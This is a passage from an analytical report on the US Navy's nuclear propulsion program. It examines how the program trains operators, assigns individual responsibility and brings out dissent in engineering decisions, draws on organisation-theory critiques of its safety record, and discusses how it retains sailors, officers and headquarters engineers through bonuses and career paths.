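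John Lehman, a former Navy secretary, described the program quite differently. In a passage that Polk quotes, he said that under Rickover's approach nobody questions higher authority and "the book and the checklist must be followed". He thought this essential for nuclear safety. Both descriptions may well be accurate, since crews follow written procedures nearly all the time but need theory in the rare cases that no procedure fits. Still, a program that examines people this often could easily end up rewarding recitation. The "A" School tells students to look for fundamental principles rather than memorise isolated facts, but it also tells them to learn equations by writing them out several times.

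It is hard to test whether the theory makes operators safer. Naval Reactors has never run a crew that learned only the steps, so there is no group to compare with. Rickover argued that no single part of his program could explain its success. He told the subcommittee that an admiral with serious engineering trouble in his conventionally powered ships had asked for a copy of one procedure that Rickover used to find faulty equipment. The admiral got it, but it did not solve his problem. If Rickover was right that each part depends on the others, we cannot tell from the program's record how much the theory contributes. The best argument for teaching theory is the crew's isolation, which is a weaker reason for an operator who can phone an expert.

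### Why officers learn enlisted jobs

The program wants its officers to be as competent in every part of the plant as the most senior chief petty officers, who are experienced enlisted supervisors. Most organisations don't require managers to be able to do every subordinate's job. The program expects the captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer to know more than anyone else aboard. Krahn says this is because they have to make correct decisions on the spot in an emergency.

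An engineering officer of the watch on a submarine sits in a control room and relies partly on reports from sailors elsewhere in the engine room. If he has stood their watches, he can better judge which reports are plausible and how long an order will take to carry out, and he is harder to deceive.

Officers have the same 24 weeks of prototype training as enlisted students but must learn all the stations, so they will know most of them less thoroughly than the specialists do. A 24-year-old with a year of training probably doesn't match a chief who has spent a decade or more on the equipment. The standard makes more sense as a goal for officers to work towards through the engineer officer's exam and the captains' course. A junior officer who believed he had already reached it might overrule a sailor who knew better.

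Polk found that humanities graduates had caught up with engineers by the engineer officer's exam, as one would expect if several years of learning the whole plant by hand made up for a weaker start. But he could not separate the effect of shipboard work from that of later study, and he counted only the first attempt at the exam.

### Live reactors and simulators

Krahn writes that the program trusted only the "real thing" for operational training, because a student on a live reactor faces the same behaviour and risks as an operator at sea. For realism, one prototype in Idaho, which started up in 1965, sat inside a section of hull that floated in a basin of water. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* says operators could make the hull rock like a ship.

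However, the reactor plants that students train on are seldom the same as those on their ships. From 1989, the program trained students in Charleston on two moored missile submarines from the 1960s. Joint Base Charleston's *Naval Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston Celebrates Major Program Milestones* (2024) reports that more than 37,000 people had trained on them by the time the program retired them in May 2024. Many of those people went on to ships with much newer reactors. The replacements are two converted attack submarines, *La Jolla* and *San Francisco*. Both have the reactor plant of the Los Angeles class, and the Navy expects to train on them for about 30 years. At the end of 2024 only 24 of its submarines belonged to that class, and it is replacing them with newer ones. Most students will therefore have to learn a different plant when they reach their ship, and by the 2040s almost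 all of them will.

A simulator could copy the plant a student will operate. It could also reproduce accidents that nobody would deliberately cause in a live reactor, and a class could repeat them until everyone responded correctly. But it reproduces only what its designers knew to include, and a real plant has worn valves and drifting instruments. Mistakes on a real plant also have real consequences, and students may learn to be careful partly because they know this.

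Nobody appears to have published a study comparing naval operators trained on simulators with those trained on live reactors. The program's preference for live reactors rests on experience and judgement. Its own record can't test that preference, because every operator has qualified on a live reactor and there is no group trained only on simulators to compare them with.

Training on live reactors is expensive. The Department of Energy budgeted $97 million in fiscal year 2026 to operate and maintain the one land prototype still running, at the Kesselring Site, although engineers also use it to test new components. The Navy pays most of the people who staff the moored ships. Live reactors also need long periods of maintenance. Houston told senators in May 2024 that workers would finish refuelling and overhauling the Kesselring reactor that year, and that training would resume early in 2025.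 By then, New York had trained no students for seven and a half years, and Charleston had to supply the whole fleet. By February 2026 the New York unit had graduated three classes on time and certified more than 200 operators (Rabbipal, 2026, *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command*). The program has removed the fuel from a second prototype at the site, so it now has only one land prototype and two moored ships to train on.

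The Navy already uses simulators alongside these reactors, from desktop programs to large trainers that reproduce a submarine's engine room, and it is now investing much more in them. Hamlin (2026), in *NAVFAC Southeast Awards $264 Million Contract for Nuclear Power Training Facility Expansion*, reports that the Navy awarded a $264 million contract in August 2026 for a simulator building in Charleston, which the contractor expects to finish by April 2030. The base's briefing describes simulators of the whole reactor and propulsion plant, with an investment of $338 million and the first class of trainees expected in the mid-2030s.

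Since the Navy also plans to keep its moored ships for decades, the new simulators will probably replace some of the hours on live reactors, but not the final qualification there. The change would be a good chance to learn how much live practice matters. The Navy could vary the hours that classes spend on the reactor, then compare how quickly their members qualify aboard ship and how often they fail.

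### Where the instructors come from

The program produces most of its own teachers. Some are operators back from a first tour at sea, but the prototypes also keep some of their strongest new graduates to teach before they go to sea. The new graduates remember what was confusing, but they have never dealt with a fault far from shore, so they need to work alongside people who have. Nuclear Power School also uses young graduates who joined the Navy to teach.

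The 2023 instruction requires instructors to keep passing exams, practical tests and interviews to stay certified. Such checks are no guarantee, since the Navy caught instructors at Charleston cheating on a qualification exam in 2014. The instruction gives the Navy's general training command administrative control of the schools, but the Naval Sea Systems Command, which includes the Navy side of Naval Reactors, decides what the schools teach.

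Hands-on training needs a lot of staff. The two Charleston schools have about 2,300 students at a time and 550 staff. About half the staff are instructors, so there are roughly eight students to each instructor. The Charleston prototype has 1,800 staff. If it trains 3,000 people a year for six months each, it has about 1,500 students at a time, fewer than its staff. Many of the staff operate and maintain the reactors, which would need a crew even without students, but a program copying prototype training would still have to find that many experienced people before it could teach anyone.

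Headquarters relies on working engineers to teach. The Bettis Reactor Engineering School had a small permanent staff, and most of its lecturers were engineers from the laboratory, which kept the courses up to date. Senior engineers at Naval Reactors teach both the newest recruits and the future captains. This takes up some of its best people's time, but it lets the office see which future captains are weak before they have ships.

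A teaching post does not seem to hold back an officer's career. Admiral Daryl Caudle, now the Navy's most senior officer, was once in charge of a moored training ship, according to a biography published by the Naval Submarine League (2026). The U.S. Navy's *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026) reports that he described his September 2026 visit to the unit as "a bit like coming home".

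A school that hires its own graduates can also pass on its own mistakes. The American Council on Education reviews Navy courses and the Council on Occupational Education helps accredit the schools, but neither outside body is likely to know whether a lesson about a classified reactor is right. The exams at headquarters are a better check on that because the examiners, though part of the same program, work on the plants and did not teach the students at school.

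Civilians provide much of the continuity, because some of the laboratory staff stay for decades while sailors leave a training unit after a few years. Captain James Diefenderfer, who commanded the New York unit until February 2026, had been a student and an instructor there. Some of the civilians who trained him were still working at the site when he left.

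## How does the program make individuals responsible and bring out disagreement?

Rickover thought most large organisations left it unclear who was responsible when something went wrong. When he took charge of the Bureau of Ships' electrical section before the Second World War, he recalled in *Doing a Job* (Rickover, 1982), one man was in charge of designing equipment, another of producing it, a third of maintaining it and a fourth of the money. Design mistakes turned up in production and production mistakes in maintenance, where somebody else had to deal with them. Rickover made one man responsible for each type of equipment, from design to repair. If anything went wrong, "I knew exactly at whom to point". He ran Naval Reactors on the same principle.

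Rickover objected mainly to committees and layers of managers who each held part of a job. In a 1979 article that Yang reprinted in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, he argued that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". He still thought several people could each be fully responsible for the same job. In his view, a manager who delegates a job still answers for all of it, as does the subordinate who takes it on, and the manager must accept the blame for the subordinate's mistakes.

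Rickover said his organisation had no precise job descriptions. He defined responsibilities by a result, such as a working submarine, so nobody could claim that a problem lay outside their duties. People could ask anyone for help. In a 1954 speech, which Yang published in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*, he called the technique "indefinite jurisdiction". He had put one officer in charge of the *Nautilus* project and another in charge of the *Seawolf*, and he kept such officers in their jobs for four to seven years. An officer who expected to move on after two or three years could leave his mistakes to a successor.

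### Putting a name on each decision

A NASA team studied Naval Reactors in 2002 and 2003, hoping to improve safety in NASA's human spaceflight program. *Naval Reactors Safety Assurance* (NASA, 2003) describes the system two decades after Rickover left. The team admired what it saw, and a Naval Reactors official checked the description for accuracy, so it is largely the office's own account of itself.

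Headquarters then had about 380 people, including 300 engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices. There were only four levels: the director, 25 section heads, their group heads, and the engineers. Each component and system had one responsible engineer, who wrote the headquarters reply to any proposal about it. Engineers with signature authority put their names on both the analysis and the decision.

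The program expects engineers to be responsible for a decision for the rest of their careers, whether they wrote the recommendation or only reviewed it. An engineer who accepts a repair that will last five years can expect to face the same problem again in five years. This works only if people stay, and NASA's team thought it did work because the office was stable. But a carrier can serve for 50 years, longer than almost any career, so the program also depends on written records. Engineers write "Why?" documents that explain the reasons for technical decisions. In 2003 they could not take official action by email, and they had to put any official telephone conversation in writing. According to Krahn, when headquarters gives a ship an approval by telephone, it confirms it in writing within 24 hours.

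Written procedures also make responsibility easier to trace. Crews and shipyard workers must follow them, and any departure needs formal, documented consideration. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said that if conditions did not match the procedure, work had to stop until engineers had revised the procedure. Before a major event such as a reactor's first start-up, auditors pick some critical components and ask who installed and inspected each one, where those people's training records are, and where the metal came from.

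Examiners from outside the ship test its reactor crew every year. The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board sends four to seven people, including one or two former commanding officers, for two or three days. They give the whole engineering department written exams, interview some of its members, read its records and watch it carry out casualty drills. The board reports to the captain's superiors and separately to Naval Reactors, so the captain cannot soften the results before they see them. The board is independent of the ship but not of the director, who sets the standards it uses.

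People outside the program do much less of the reviewing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, examines new reactor designs with its advisory committee, and Congress's audit agency does occasional reviews. NASA's team noted that adding more outsiders is difficult because the more independent reviewers are, the less they usually know about the system they are reviewing.

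### A contractor's proposal at headquarters

NASA's description lets us trace a proposal from a laboratory to a decision. Suppose an engineer at Bettis thinks a reactor plant valve should use a different alloy.

The laboratory has to reach its own view first. Its staff may not ask headquarters to agree in advance, because the laboratory's assessment would then no longer be independent. Specialists in all the related fields review the proposal. If any disagree, the author must include the objection in the letter and explain why the laboratory did not act on it. An objection that concerns reactor safety must also go to the laboratory's general manager. The author then sends the letter to everyone with an interest in it at Bettis, Knolls and headquarters.

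At headquarters, the engineer in charge of the valve questions the laboratory's staff, often more than once, and asks other sections for comments. The engineer then decides whether to approve the change and writes the reply. This first version, called a "tissue", has to be the engineer's best effort, not a rough draft for others to fix. The engineer lists the people who must formally agree ("concur") and those who will only receive a copy. For a valve, the first list would probably include the fluid systems section, the materials section and the project officer for the ships that use it. Anyone who receives a copy can ask to join the first list or suggest someone else, so the engineer cannot easily leave out a colleague who might object.

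The director gets a pink copy at the same time. He can put any letter on hold, and the author and section head usually have to satisfy him before it goes out. Each concurring engineer has to decide whether the change is sound in their own field and whether it is a good idea overall. Suppose the materials engineer thinks the new alloy might crack. The author and the materials engineer try to settle the question themselves, and then their section heads may step in. If they still cannot agree, whoever objects writes a dissent, and the director hears both sides, then decides or orders more analysis.

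If the new valve would substantially change how sailors run the plant, operators on shore duty must also review it, and a ship may try the procedure before the rest of the fleet uses it. A reply that changes substantially during review must go back to those who already concurred, or circulate again with a new pink copy. If the laboratory thinks the final answer is technically wrong, headquarters still expects it to object. Urgent equipment problems follow a different route but still need written records and all necessary reviews.

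The section responsible for reactor safety has no special veto in this process. Its engineers advise and concur like everyone else, and disputes with them go to the director in the usual way. The program doesn't want other engineers to think of safety as somebody else's job. NASA's team saw a similar trade-off in its own options, since each extra person with a veto reduces the project manager's authority and makes it harder to hold the manager accountable for the result.

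The procedure lets engineers object, but NASA's team did not report how many letters ended in a written dissent or how often the director sided with the dissenter.

### The demanding customer

A headquarters that checks so much could end up doing its contractors' work. In a 2003 briefing, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program said that headquarters gave technical approval for almost every design detail and procedure, and described itself as a "knowledgeable and demanding customer". *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities* (Crawford, 1996) explains what a demanding customer should and should not do. Crawford was by then a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites.

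Crawford thought a customer should use its own experts only to make the contractor manage its work well. He describes a customer whose engineers find mediocre work in a contractor's preliminary design and suggest better ideas, which the contractor adopts because it is anxious to please. Both sides are pleased, but the contractor now has no reason to improve, and the customer can no longer judge the design objectively because it has designed part of it. Crawford advised taking the weakness quickly to the contractor's senior managers and insisting that they correct it. He thought this took a few very competent people, and that adding staff to cope with a weak contractor usually made matters worse.

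He also thought that contractors assign their best people to their most demanding customers. Crawford and Krahn's later version of the essay, *The Demanding Customer and the Hollow Organization* (1998), extends the argument to any organisation that contracts out most of its work. They argue that outsourcing increases the need for technical staff, and that close attention to detail isn't necessarily micromanagement, because small problems build up into delays and rework.

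Naval Reactors seems to follow this advice in some ways. Its engineers don't normally check the laboratories' calculations in depth, but when they want a thorough check, they can ask one laboratory to review the other's work. For a new reactor, headquarters sets the requirements, one laboratory leads the design, and the other reviews it and contributes ideas. But because headquarters engineers approve almost every detail, they must sometimes be tempted to improve a proposal themselves instead of sending it back. The rule that laboratories make recommendations without consulting headquarters first is one protection against this.

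Rickover claimed in 1954 that he had never had to order a contractor to do anything, because the two sides argued until they agreed. When arguments had damaged trust, he sent his staff and the contractor's away together for a weekend, a week or longer, for what his staff called "Quaker meetings". These had no agenda or rules of debate and lasted until the two sides had settled their differences. This is Rickover's own account, given to naval officers, and a contractor that depended on him for work may not have felt that it was arguing as an equal.

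Field representatives are most at risk of taking the contractor's side because they work among its staff every day. Crawford's remedy was to replace any representative who had begun to see things as the contractor did. Naval Reactors also reduces this risk by sending experienced headquarters engineers for a limited time. Krahn says those who did well could expect a senior job at headquarters when they returned, so they had good reason to stay loyal to it.

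In 2003 the main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. A laboratory therefore had little financial reason to hide a delay or rush a test, but also little reason to save money. The two laboratories worked only for the program, and many suppliers sold a large part of their output to it.

Crawford contrasted this with the rest of the Department of Energy, which had long left technical questions to its contractors. At Pantex, the Texas plant that takes apart nuclear weapons, the board's staff found that workers were changing disassembly procedures without sending the changes for review to the weapons laboratories, which had written the original procedures and knew the most about the weapons. Under the Naval Reactors system, someone would have had to write a letter and get the specialists to concur.

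### How bad news reaches the director

Rickover had about forty people reporting directly to him, though management textbooks of his day advised five to seven. He argued that capable people needed only a few minutes of his time and would leave if they had to wait for decisions. Twenty years later, NASA's team again counted about forty direct reports, consisting of the 25 section heads and the heads of field offices and contractors.

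Many other people write to the director. In 2003 the heads of field offices, their technical assistants and the general managers of the main contractors wrote to him every two weeks. Many of the managers just below them wrote every four weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months while their ships were operating and every month during maintenance. With 82 nuclear ships in the fleet, the captains alone must have sent more than 300 letters a year. The heads of the field offices and main contractors also spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks.

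Rickover wanted to hear about problems "in plain English", directly from the person who had found them. He distrusted management information systems because they gave a busy executive only the details they were designed to collect. Several people wrote separately about the same shipyard, so a manager who kept quiet about a problem would have to worry that the field representative had already mentioned it. The author of a letter must also discuss the issue with the responsible headquarters engineer, who can then start work on it and correct any misunderstanding.

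Besides the letters, ships and sites must report anything that departs from normal operation, including human error and training problems. Headquarters engineers review each report, the director gets a copy, and other parts of the program receive it so they can avoid the same problem. The program sorts problems into incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies. After an incident, the ship's captain or the head of the site must write to the director personally.

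The theory is that crews who deal with small problems will have fewer large ones. In the course for future captains, one instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and the next about picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller, to show how a trivial leak can grow if people ignore it. The theory is sound where small and large accidents have the same causes. Small problems would give less warning of an accident caused by a hidden design flaw, which might not cause any small problems first.

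### Looking for the minority view

Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed as well as for their own, and to do it on paper, where weak arguments are easier to see. He also expected managers to give up their own projects when the evidence turned against them, and he recalled asking Congress to end one that it had funded largely on his word. Bowman told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing differing opinions. The program requires managers to make sure that someone examines a proposal critically even if nobody objects to it.

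The program teaches the importance of disagreement partly through the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals, called O-rings, from working. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch. Starting in 1996, the Knolls laboratory ran a three-hour seminar on the accident, drawing partly on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. A materials expert explained how the seal had failed and who had known what at each stage. The laboratory's general manager then led a discussion that emphasised that managers must seek out minority opinions.

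NASA's team and 15 senior NASA managers attended the seminar's 143rd session on 15 May 2003. By then the seminar had trained more than 5,000 people, about 35 per session. NASA had lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, three and a half months earlier, and Bowman told the visitors that he had changed nothing for their benefit. NASA had no equivalent compulsory training for its managers, though it later tried to adopt some of the program's practices. The program has never had a reactor accident, so it has to learn from other people's. It also teaches lessons from the civilian accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and from a fatal 1961 accident at an Army reactor, SL-1.

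Attendance figures don't show whether anyone became more willing to speak up. It is also hard to know how freely people disagreed with Rickover, given how he treated some of the candidates he interviewed. An engineer who got through one of those interviews might have been unusually willing to argue with him or unusually careful not to.

### What organisation theorists make of it

According to *Culture and High Reliability*, a page from the management research podcast Talking About Organizations, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts coined the term "high reliability organization" in 1987 for organisations that do complex, dangerous work with very few accidents. Their best-known cases were nuclear-powered carriers, where they studied flight operations rather than the reactors. They found that people on the flight deck followed the hierarchy in quiet periods. In busy periods, authority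 moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

In a 1995 article on nuclear submarines, Paul Bierly and J.C. Spender tried to explain how an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. Complex technology seems to need central control, because no small group understands all of it. But faults can spread quickly, so the people on the spot need the freedom to act. Bierly and Spender found much of the answer in culture. Operators who have absorbed the same training and values as headquarters will usually act as headquarters would want without having to ask. This fits the program well. Engineers ashore argue over designs and procedures for as long as they need to, and crews who have learned the reasons behind them then act alone.

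One of the podcast's speakers, who had experience of high-risk systems, thought the article left out much of what nuclear operators do. The *Summary of Episode 11 on Bierly and Spender* lists his examples, including the letters to the admiral, watch teams' habit of backing each other up, and critiques, which are the meetings crews hold after something goes wrong. He noted that much of the knowledge that comes out in critiques is never written down, despite Rickover's insistence on putting things in writing.

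The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and failures spread too fast to stop. He put nuclear power stations in this group, and thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

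Naval reactors may be less exposed to this than Perrow's examples. NASA's team judged that the reactors respond slowly and have large safety margins, and that failures on the shuttle, or elsewhere on a submarine, could turn into a catastrophe much faster. The control rooms are simpler too. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. A naval plant has alarms only for conditions that need an operator to respond, and doesn't routinely run with any of those conditions uncorrected. If Perrow is right, simple reactors could explain much of the program's record, and the letters and signatures might matter less. But the two explanations overlap, since Rickover's organisation insisted on simple reactors.

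In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's control of its nuclear weapons. The system looked reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan found a series of near-accidents. He thought secrecy and officials' concern for their reputations had made it harder to learn from them. He also thought strong military discipline, which reliability researchers tend to praise, could encourage people to protect their organisation. Naval Reactors has the same discipline and much of the same secrecy.

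Sagan later added that people may take less care when they know others are checking the same thing. This is a serious problem for the concurrence system, because five engineers who sign a letter might each assume that the other four have read it closely. Naval Reactors tries to prevent this by asking each engineer to judge the whole proposal as well as their own part of it. Counting how often a concurring engineer catches a mistake that everyone before had missed would test the system, but the program does not appear to have published such figures.

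### Does personal blame discourage reporting?

If a system makes it easy to find the person responsible, people may hide their mistakes. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that an organisation depends on its staff to report errors, and that they will do so only if they trust it not to punish honest mistakes. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital nursing units supports him. She expected better-led units to have fewer medication errors, but they had more on record. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to admit errors.

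The program tries to separate finding out what happened from deciding what to do about it. When something goes wrong, managers quickly gather the people involved for a critique. According to NASA's team, this meeting is only for establishing facts, not assigning blame. For the most significant events, a second meeting usually looks for the underlying causes and decides on corrections. Before an inspection, each shipyard or training site also has to write an honest assessment of its weaknesses, and the inspectors criticise it for any problem it missed. A manager who reports a fault therefore looks better than one who leaves it for the inspectors to find.

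The best outside evidence comes from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which spent 14 months in the early 1990s reviewing the program's laboratories and prototype reactors. The prototypes had produced about 12,000 event reports since they began operating, and the auditors read more than 1,700 of them. Most described trivial matters, such as blown fuses, loose wires and students' procedural mistakes. Field offices had carried out 919 formal audits at the laboratories in three years, on average more than one every working day. The auditors told Congress that they had found no significant deficiencies.

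The large number of reports about small mistakes suggests that people aren't afraid to report them, but the prototypes are full of instructors and inspectors who might notice a mistake anyway. A submarine on patrol has only its own crew to notice mistakes, and some crews have falsified their logs. Captains also have a reason to play down a problem, because an incident requires a personal letter to the director, while a near miss usually goes no further than a formal management review.

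Rickover's rule that managers must accept the blame for their subordinates could either encourage or discourage the reporting of mistakes. A sailor may find it easier to admit a mistake if the chief engineer will answer for it, but the chief engineer then has more reason to keep it quiet. Naval Reactors could investigate this by comparing what the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board finds on each ship with what the crew had already reported. If some captains' crews regularly left more for the board to discover, it would be worth asking how those captains treat people who admit mistakes.

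## How does the program keep enough trained people?

Engineers at Naval Reactors have to stay for decades to remain answerable for their decisions that long. Sailors can have shorter careers, as long as the schools replace those who leave and enough experienced operators stay to supervise the new ones. The program therefore offers different terms to enlisted sailors, officers and headquarters engineers.

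### The enlisted ladder

Enlisted sailors spend about two years training ashore and four and a half years on their first ship, according to John Barrientos in *The U.S. Navy Has a Nuclear Workforce Problem*. Barrientos was the reactor officer of the carrier *Carl Vinson*, in charge of about 30 officers and 500 enlisted sailors. He says a first enlistment lasts five years, too short to finish that tour, so many sailors extend for two years and then leave. NASA's team wrote in 2003 that crews stayed with the same plant for two to three years at a time. That figure may mainly describe officers, or tours may have become longer since.

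A sailor who stays usually gets a job ashore and then goes to a second ship. In October 2025 the U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Command Career Counselor Newsletter 3Q25* (2025) promised many mid-career sailors that they could stay ashore until the agreed end of their first shore tour. Presumably some had been sent back to sea early to fill gaps. The newsletter also announced that sailors could re-enlist when they graduate from prototype training, before they have found out what life on a ship is like.

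Nuclear sailors also have their own route to promotion. The Navy now ties promotion to a particular job in 14 other trades, according to Military Times' *Navy's billet-based advancement shift leaves nuclear sailors on separate path* (2026). These include ordinary electrician's mates and machinist's mates, but not their nuclear counterparts. In the 14 trades, a sailor who has passed the exam for the next grade can apply ten times a year, for up to six higher-grade jobs each time, and is promoted on arriving at the new job. A captain can also nominate a sailor for a vacant higher-grade job on the same ship.

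The U.S. Navy's *Calendar Year 2026 Nuclear Meritorious Advancement Program* (2026) describes a faster way for nuclear sailors to reach grades E-5 and E-6, the two below chief petty officer. Captains can nominate any number of sailors, ranking each against the other nuclear sailors aboard and listing the qualifications each nominee has earned. Boards run by the fleet's submarine, surface and other commands then choose among the nominees, up to an annual quota allocated by a nuclear personnel office in Washington. Promotion to E-6 requires about two years as an E-5, but an E-4 has no minimum wait.

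The Navy did not tell Military Times why it keeps nuclear sailors out of the newer system. Reactor work may not be the whole reason, because U.S. Navy guidance for the September 2026 exams also excludes E-6 submariners in non-nuclear trades. One practical advantage of the nuclear scheme is that a sailor can be promoted without moving to a particular job. If she had to change ships, she would need to qualify again on a new plant, and her old ship would lose an experienced operator.

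### Paying officers to take the next job

The Navy's most expensive decision point for officers comes after the first sea tour. By then an officer may be qualified to head a department, and civilian employers would also want to hire him.

The Navy offers such officers a continuation bonus, an annual payment for agreeing to serve beyond their existing obligation. The U.S. Navy's *Change Two to OPNAVINST 7220.11D Nuclear Officer Incentive Pay* (2014) changed the rates "due to declining retention rates". Military.com's *Navy Officers Get Higher Nuclear Bonus* (2017) reports that the Navy raised the annual payment for some officers that year from $30,000 to $35,000, a rate previously limited to certain submarine jobs. The rate has been $50,000 since February 2025, under the U.S. Navy's *Change to Nuclear Officer Bonus and Incentive Pay Rates* (2025). Consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between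 the 2017 and 2025 increases, so the latest increase was worth only about 10% after inflation.

The contract conditions show which jobs the Navy worries about filling. An officer signing a first contract, normally for at least three years, must complete a tour as a submarine department head or, in the surface fleet, as a principal assistant. Officers who have held a major command, usually as long-serving captains, can receive $60,000 a year if they sign for at least two years and agree either to do another job after that command or to stay until they have to retire. The program needs such officers ashore as examiners and supervisors.

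The U.S. Navy also lists bonuses for joining, extra pay for submarine duty, and an annual payment it nicknames "Rent-a-Nuke". The Navy has raised the continuation bonus several times, but that doesn't prove the bonus works, because the Navy may only have been keeping up with other employers' pay. A fair test would compare officers just before and just after a rate change and account for the civilian job market.

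### Five years to earn a place at headquarters

Most technical staff at headquarters start as naval officers and commit to the program for five years. Naval Reactors then assesses their work and, according to NASA's team, offers the best of them a choice between staying as naval officers and becoming civil servants in the same organisation.

The Navy has long reassigned its engineers every few years. With the civilian option, they can now avoid this by leaving the Navy's promotion system while staying in the program. Even the managers of support functions, such as the head of public communications, have technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

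The five-year trial also lets managers at Naval Reactors see whether engineers chosen mostly on grades and interviews write clear recommendations, notice other people's mistakes and learn from their own. But most recruits spend much of their first year on courses, so the program gets perhaps four years of useful work from someone who leaves at the end. A headquarters with 300 engineers would need 60 new ones a year if everybody left after five years, but only 20 if they stayed for 15 on average, which would let it be more selective.

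### What shorter careers cost

Operators are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. The following numbers are an illustration and not the program's own. Suppose 3,000 people enter training every year, 10% fail, and those who pass serve for an average of six years afterwards. Once the numbers have settled, the size of the force is:

3,000 entrants × 0.9 × 6 years = 16,200 operators

If average service fell to five years, keeping 16,200 operators would take 3,240 graduates a year, and therefore 3,600 entrants, 20% more than 3,000. Better teaching could not make up the difference, because 3,000 entrants a year would sustain a force of only 15,000 even if nobody failed.

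The prototypes would also need room for about 300 more students at any time, since each of the extra 600 would spend about six months there. The Charleston prototype has more staff than students, and at the same ratio they would require about 360 more staff. Many of the added staff would have to be experienced operators, whom the ships would already be short of. The ships would also wait up to 20 months for the first extra enlisted sailors to finish training, and those sailors would arrive as beginners.

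If every sailor in the example left after four and a half years on a first ship, the schools would need 4,000 entrants a year. But if one graduate in ten stayed an extra six years, the force would grow by 1,620, which would otherwise take 300 more entrants a year. Those who stayed would also be the people with enough experience to supervise and teach.

Large re-enlistment bonuses can make sense because training a new operator costs several hundred thousand dollars, by Barrientos's estimate. He writes that an enlisted electronics technician who re-enlists for four years can receive up to $2,500 a month extra, or $120,000 in all. But the Navy pays the bonus to everyone who qualifies, including sailors who would have stayed anyway. If only one in three recipients would otherwise have left, the Navy spends up to $360,000 for each sailor it persuades to stay. That may still be worth paying for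 someone who already knows the job, but it is much closer to the cost of training a replacement.

### How short of people is the program?

Published retention rates can look healthy while many sailors are leaving. Barrientos notes that some nuclear electrical jobs have retention rates in the mid-eighties, while some jobs in other services keep fewer than half of their people. He thinks the nuclear rate is misleading because it counts sailors who extend for two years only to finish their first tour at sea. The share still in the Navy a year after leaving their first ship would be more useful, but he does not give it. His evidence comes mostly from asking his own crew why they had joined and what they planned to do next. They served on a single carrier, and submariners may well have different reasons for staying or leaving.

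He was still in a good position to see who left. An "overwhelming majority" of his sailors told him they had joined partly to further their education and careers, and many had planned their exit before they arrived. The program contributes to these departures by selecting people who can learn difficult technical subjects and giving them an expensive education, which makes them attractive to other employers.

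The 11 carriers in service have around 5,700 people in their reactor departments, if the *Carl Vinson* is typical of its class and the newer *Gerald R. Ford* needs about a hundred fewer. If they all stayed for four and a half years, the Navy would have to replace nearly 1,300 a year, though some replacements would be experienced sailors returning from jobs ashore. These numbers should fall gradually as Ford-class carriers replace the older ones.

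Staffing has improved across the Navy as a whole. In *Statement of Admiral James W. Kilby*, Kilby (2026), the Navy's second most senior officer, told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy had enlisted 44,096 new sailors in fiscal year 2025, above its goal of 40,600, and had met its enlisted retention targets. Unfilled jobs at sea fell from about 23,000 at the start of that year to 18,000 in February 2026, and the Navy aimed to reach 13,000 by the end of September. Officer retention was still a problem in some fields. Kilby listed submarine and surface warfare among the fields where the Navy pays people to stay, but he did not say how many of the unfilled jobs were nuclear.

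These totals are weak evidence about nuclear recruiting. The program's schools graduate about 2,600 people a year, officers included, so only about one Navy recruit in twenty is likely to become a nuclear operator. The Navy could exceed its overall recruiting goal and still struggle to find enough recruits with high scores in mathematics and science. A shortage might also lead to longer tours or cancelled shore jobs before any ship went to sea with empty watch stations.

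Some of the Navy's recent success in keeping sailors came from relaxing its rule that enlisted sailors must leave if they have not reached a certain grade after a set number of years. The rule pushes out good technicians who don't want to become managers, and Barrientos thinks it harms retention. Kilby reported that a pilot scheme suspending the rule had kept 2,174 sailors, and that another initiative had kept 2,789 who were thinking of leaving at the end of their contracts. Both figures cover the whole Navy, so the nuclear share may be small. But the nuclear program has more reason than most to keep an operator with fifteen years' experience, even if she never becomes a chief.

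### Competing with civilian employers

According to Barrientos, an enlisted electronics technician in San Diego with three years' service earns about $6,000 a month, or $8,500 ($102,000 a year) with the largest re-enlistment bonus, while equivalent civilian nuclear jobs start at $120,000 to $150,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because sailors usually receive part of their pay as an untaxed housing allowance and get free health care. But civilian workers don't spend eight to ten months away from home with a slow internet connection, and many of the sailors he spoke to were tired of the long hours.

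Beyond pay, he wants the Navy to help officers qualify as licensed professional engineers, give enlisted sailors a standard route to professional licences, and offer more jobs ashore. The licences might attract recruits and keep them in the Navy until they had earned one, but would also make it easier for them to leave afterwards. Offering more jobs ashore seems more likely to keep people, since it deals directly with the strain of life at sea.

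The shore organisations also compete for staff. Houston, the director, told senators in May 2025 that the program faced an "aggressive talent market within the nuclear enterprise". He meant its civilian and contractor workforce, and said many of its experts stay because the work directly supports national defence. In April 2026 he said that attracting and keeping qualified people was "increasingly challenging". He was asking for money both times, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty, though he also had a reason not to alarm the committee.

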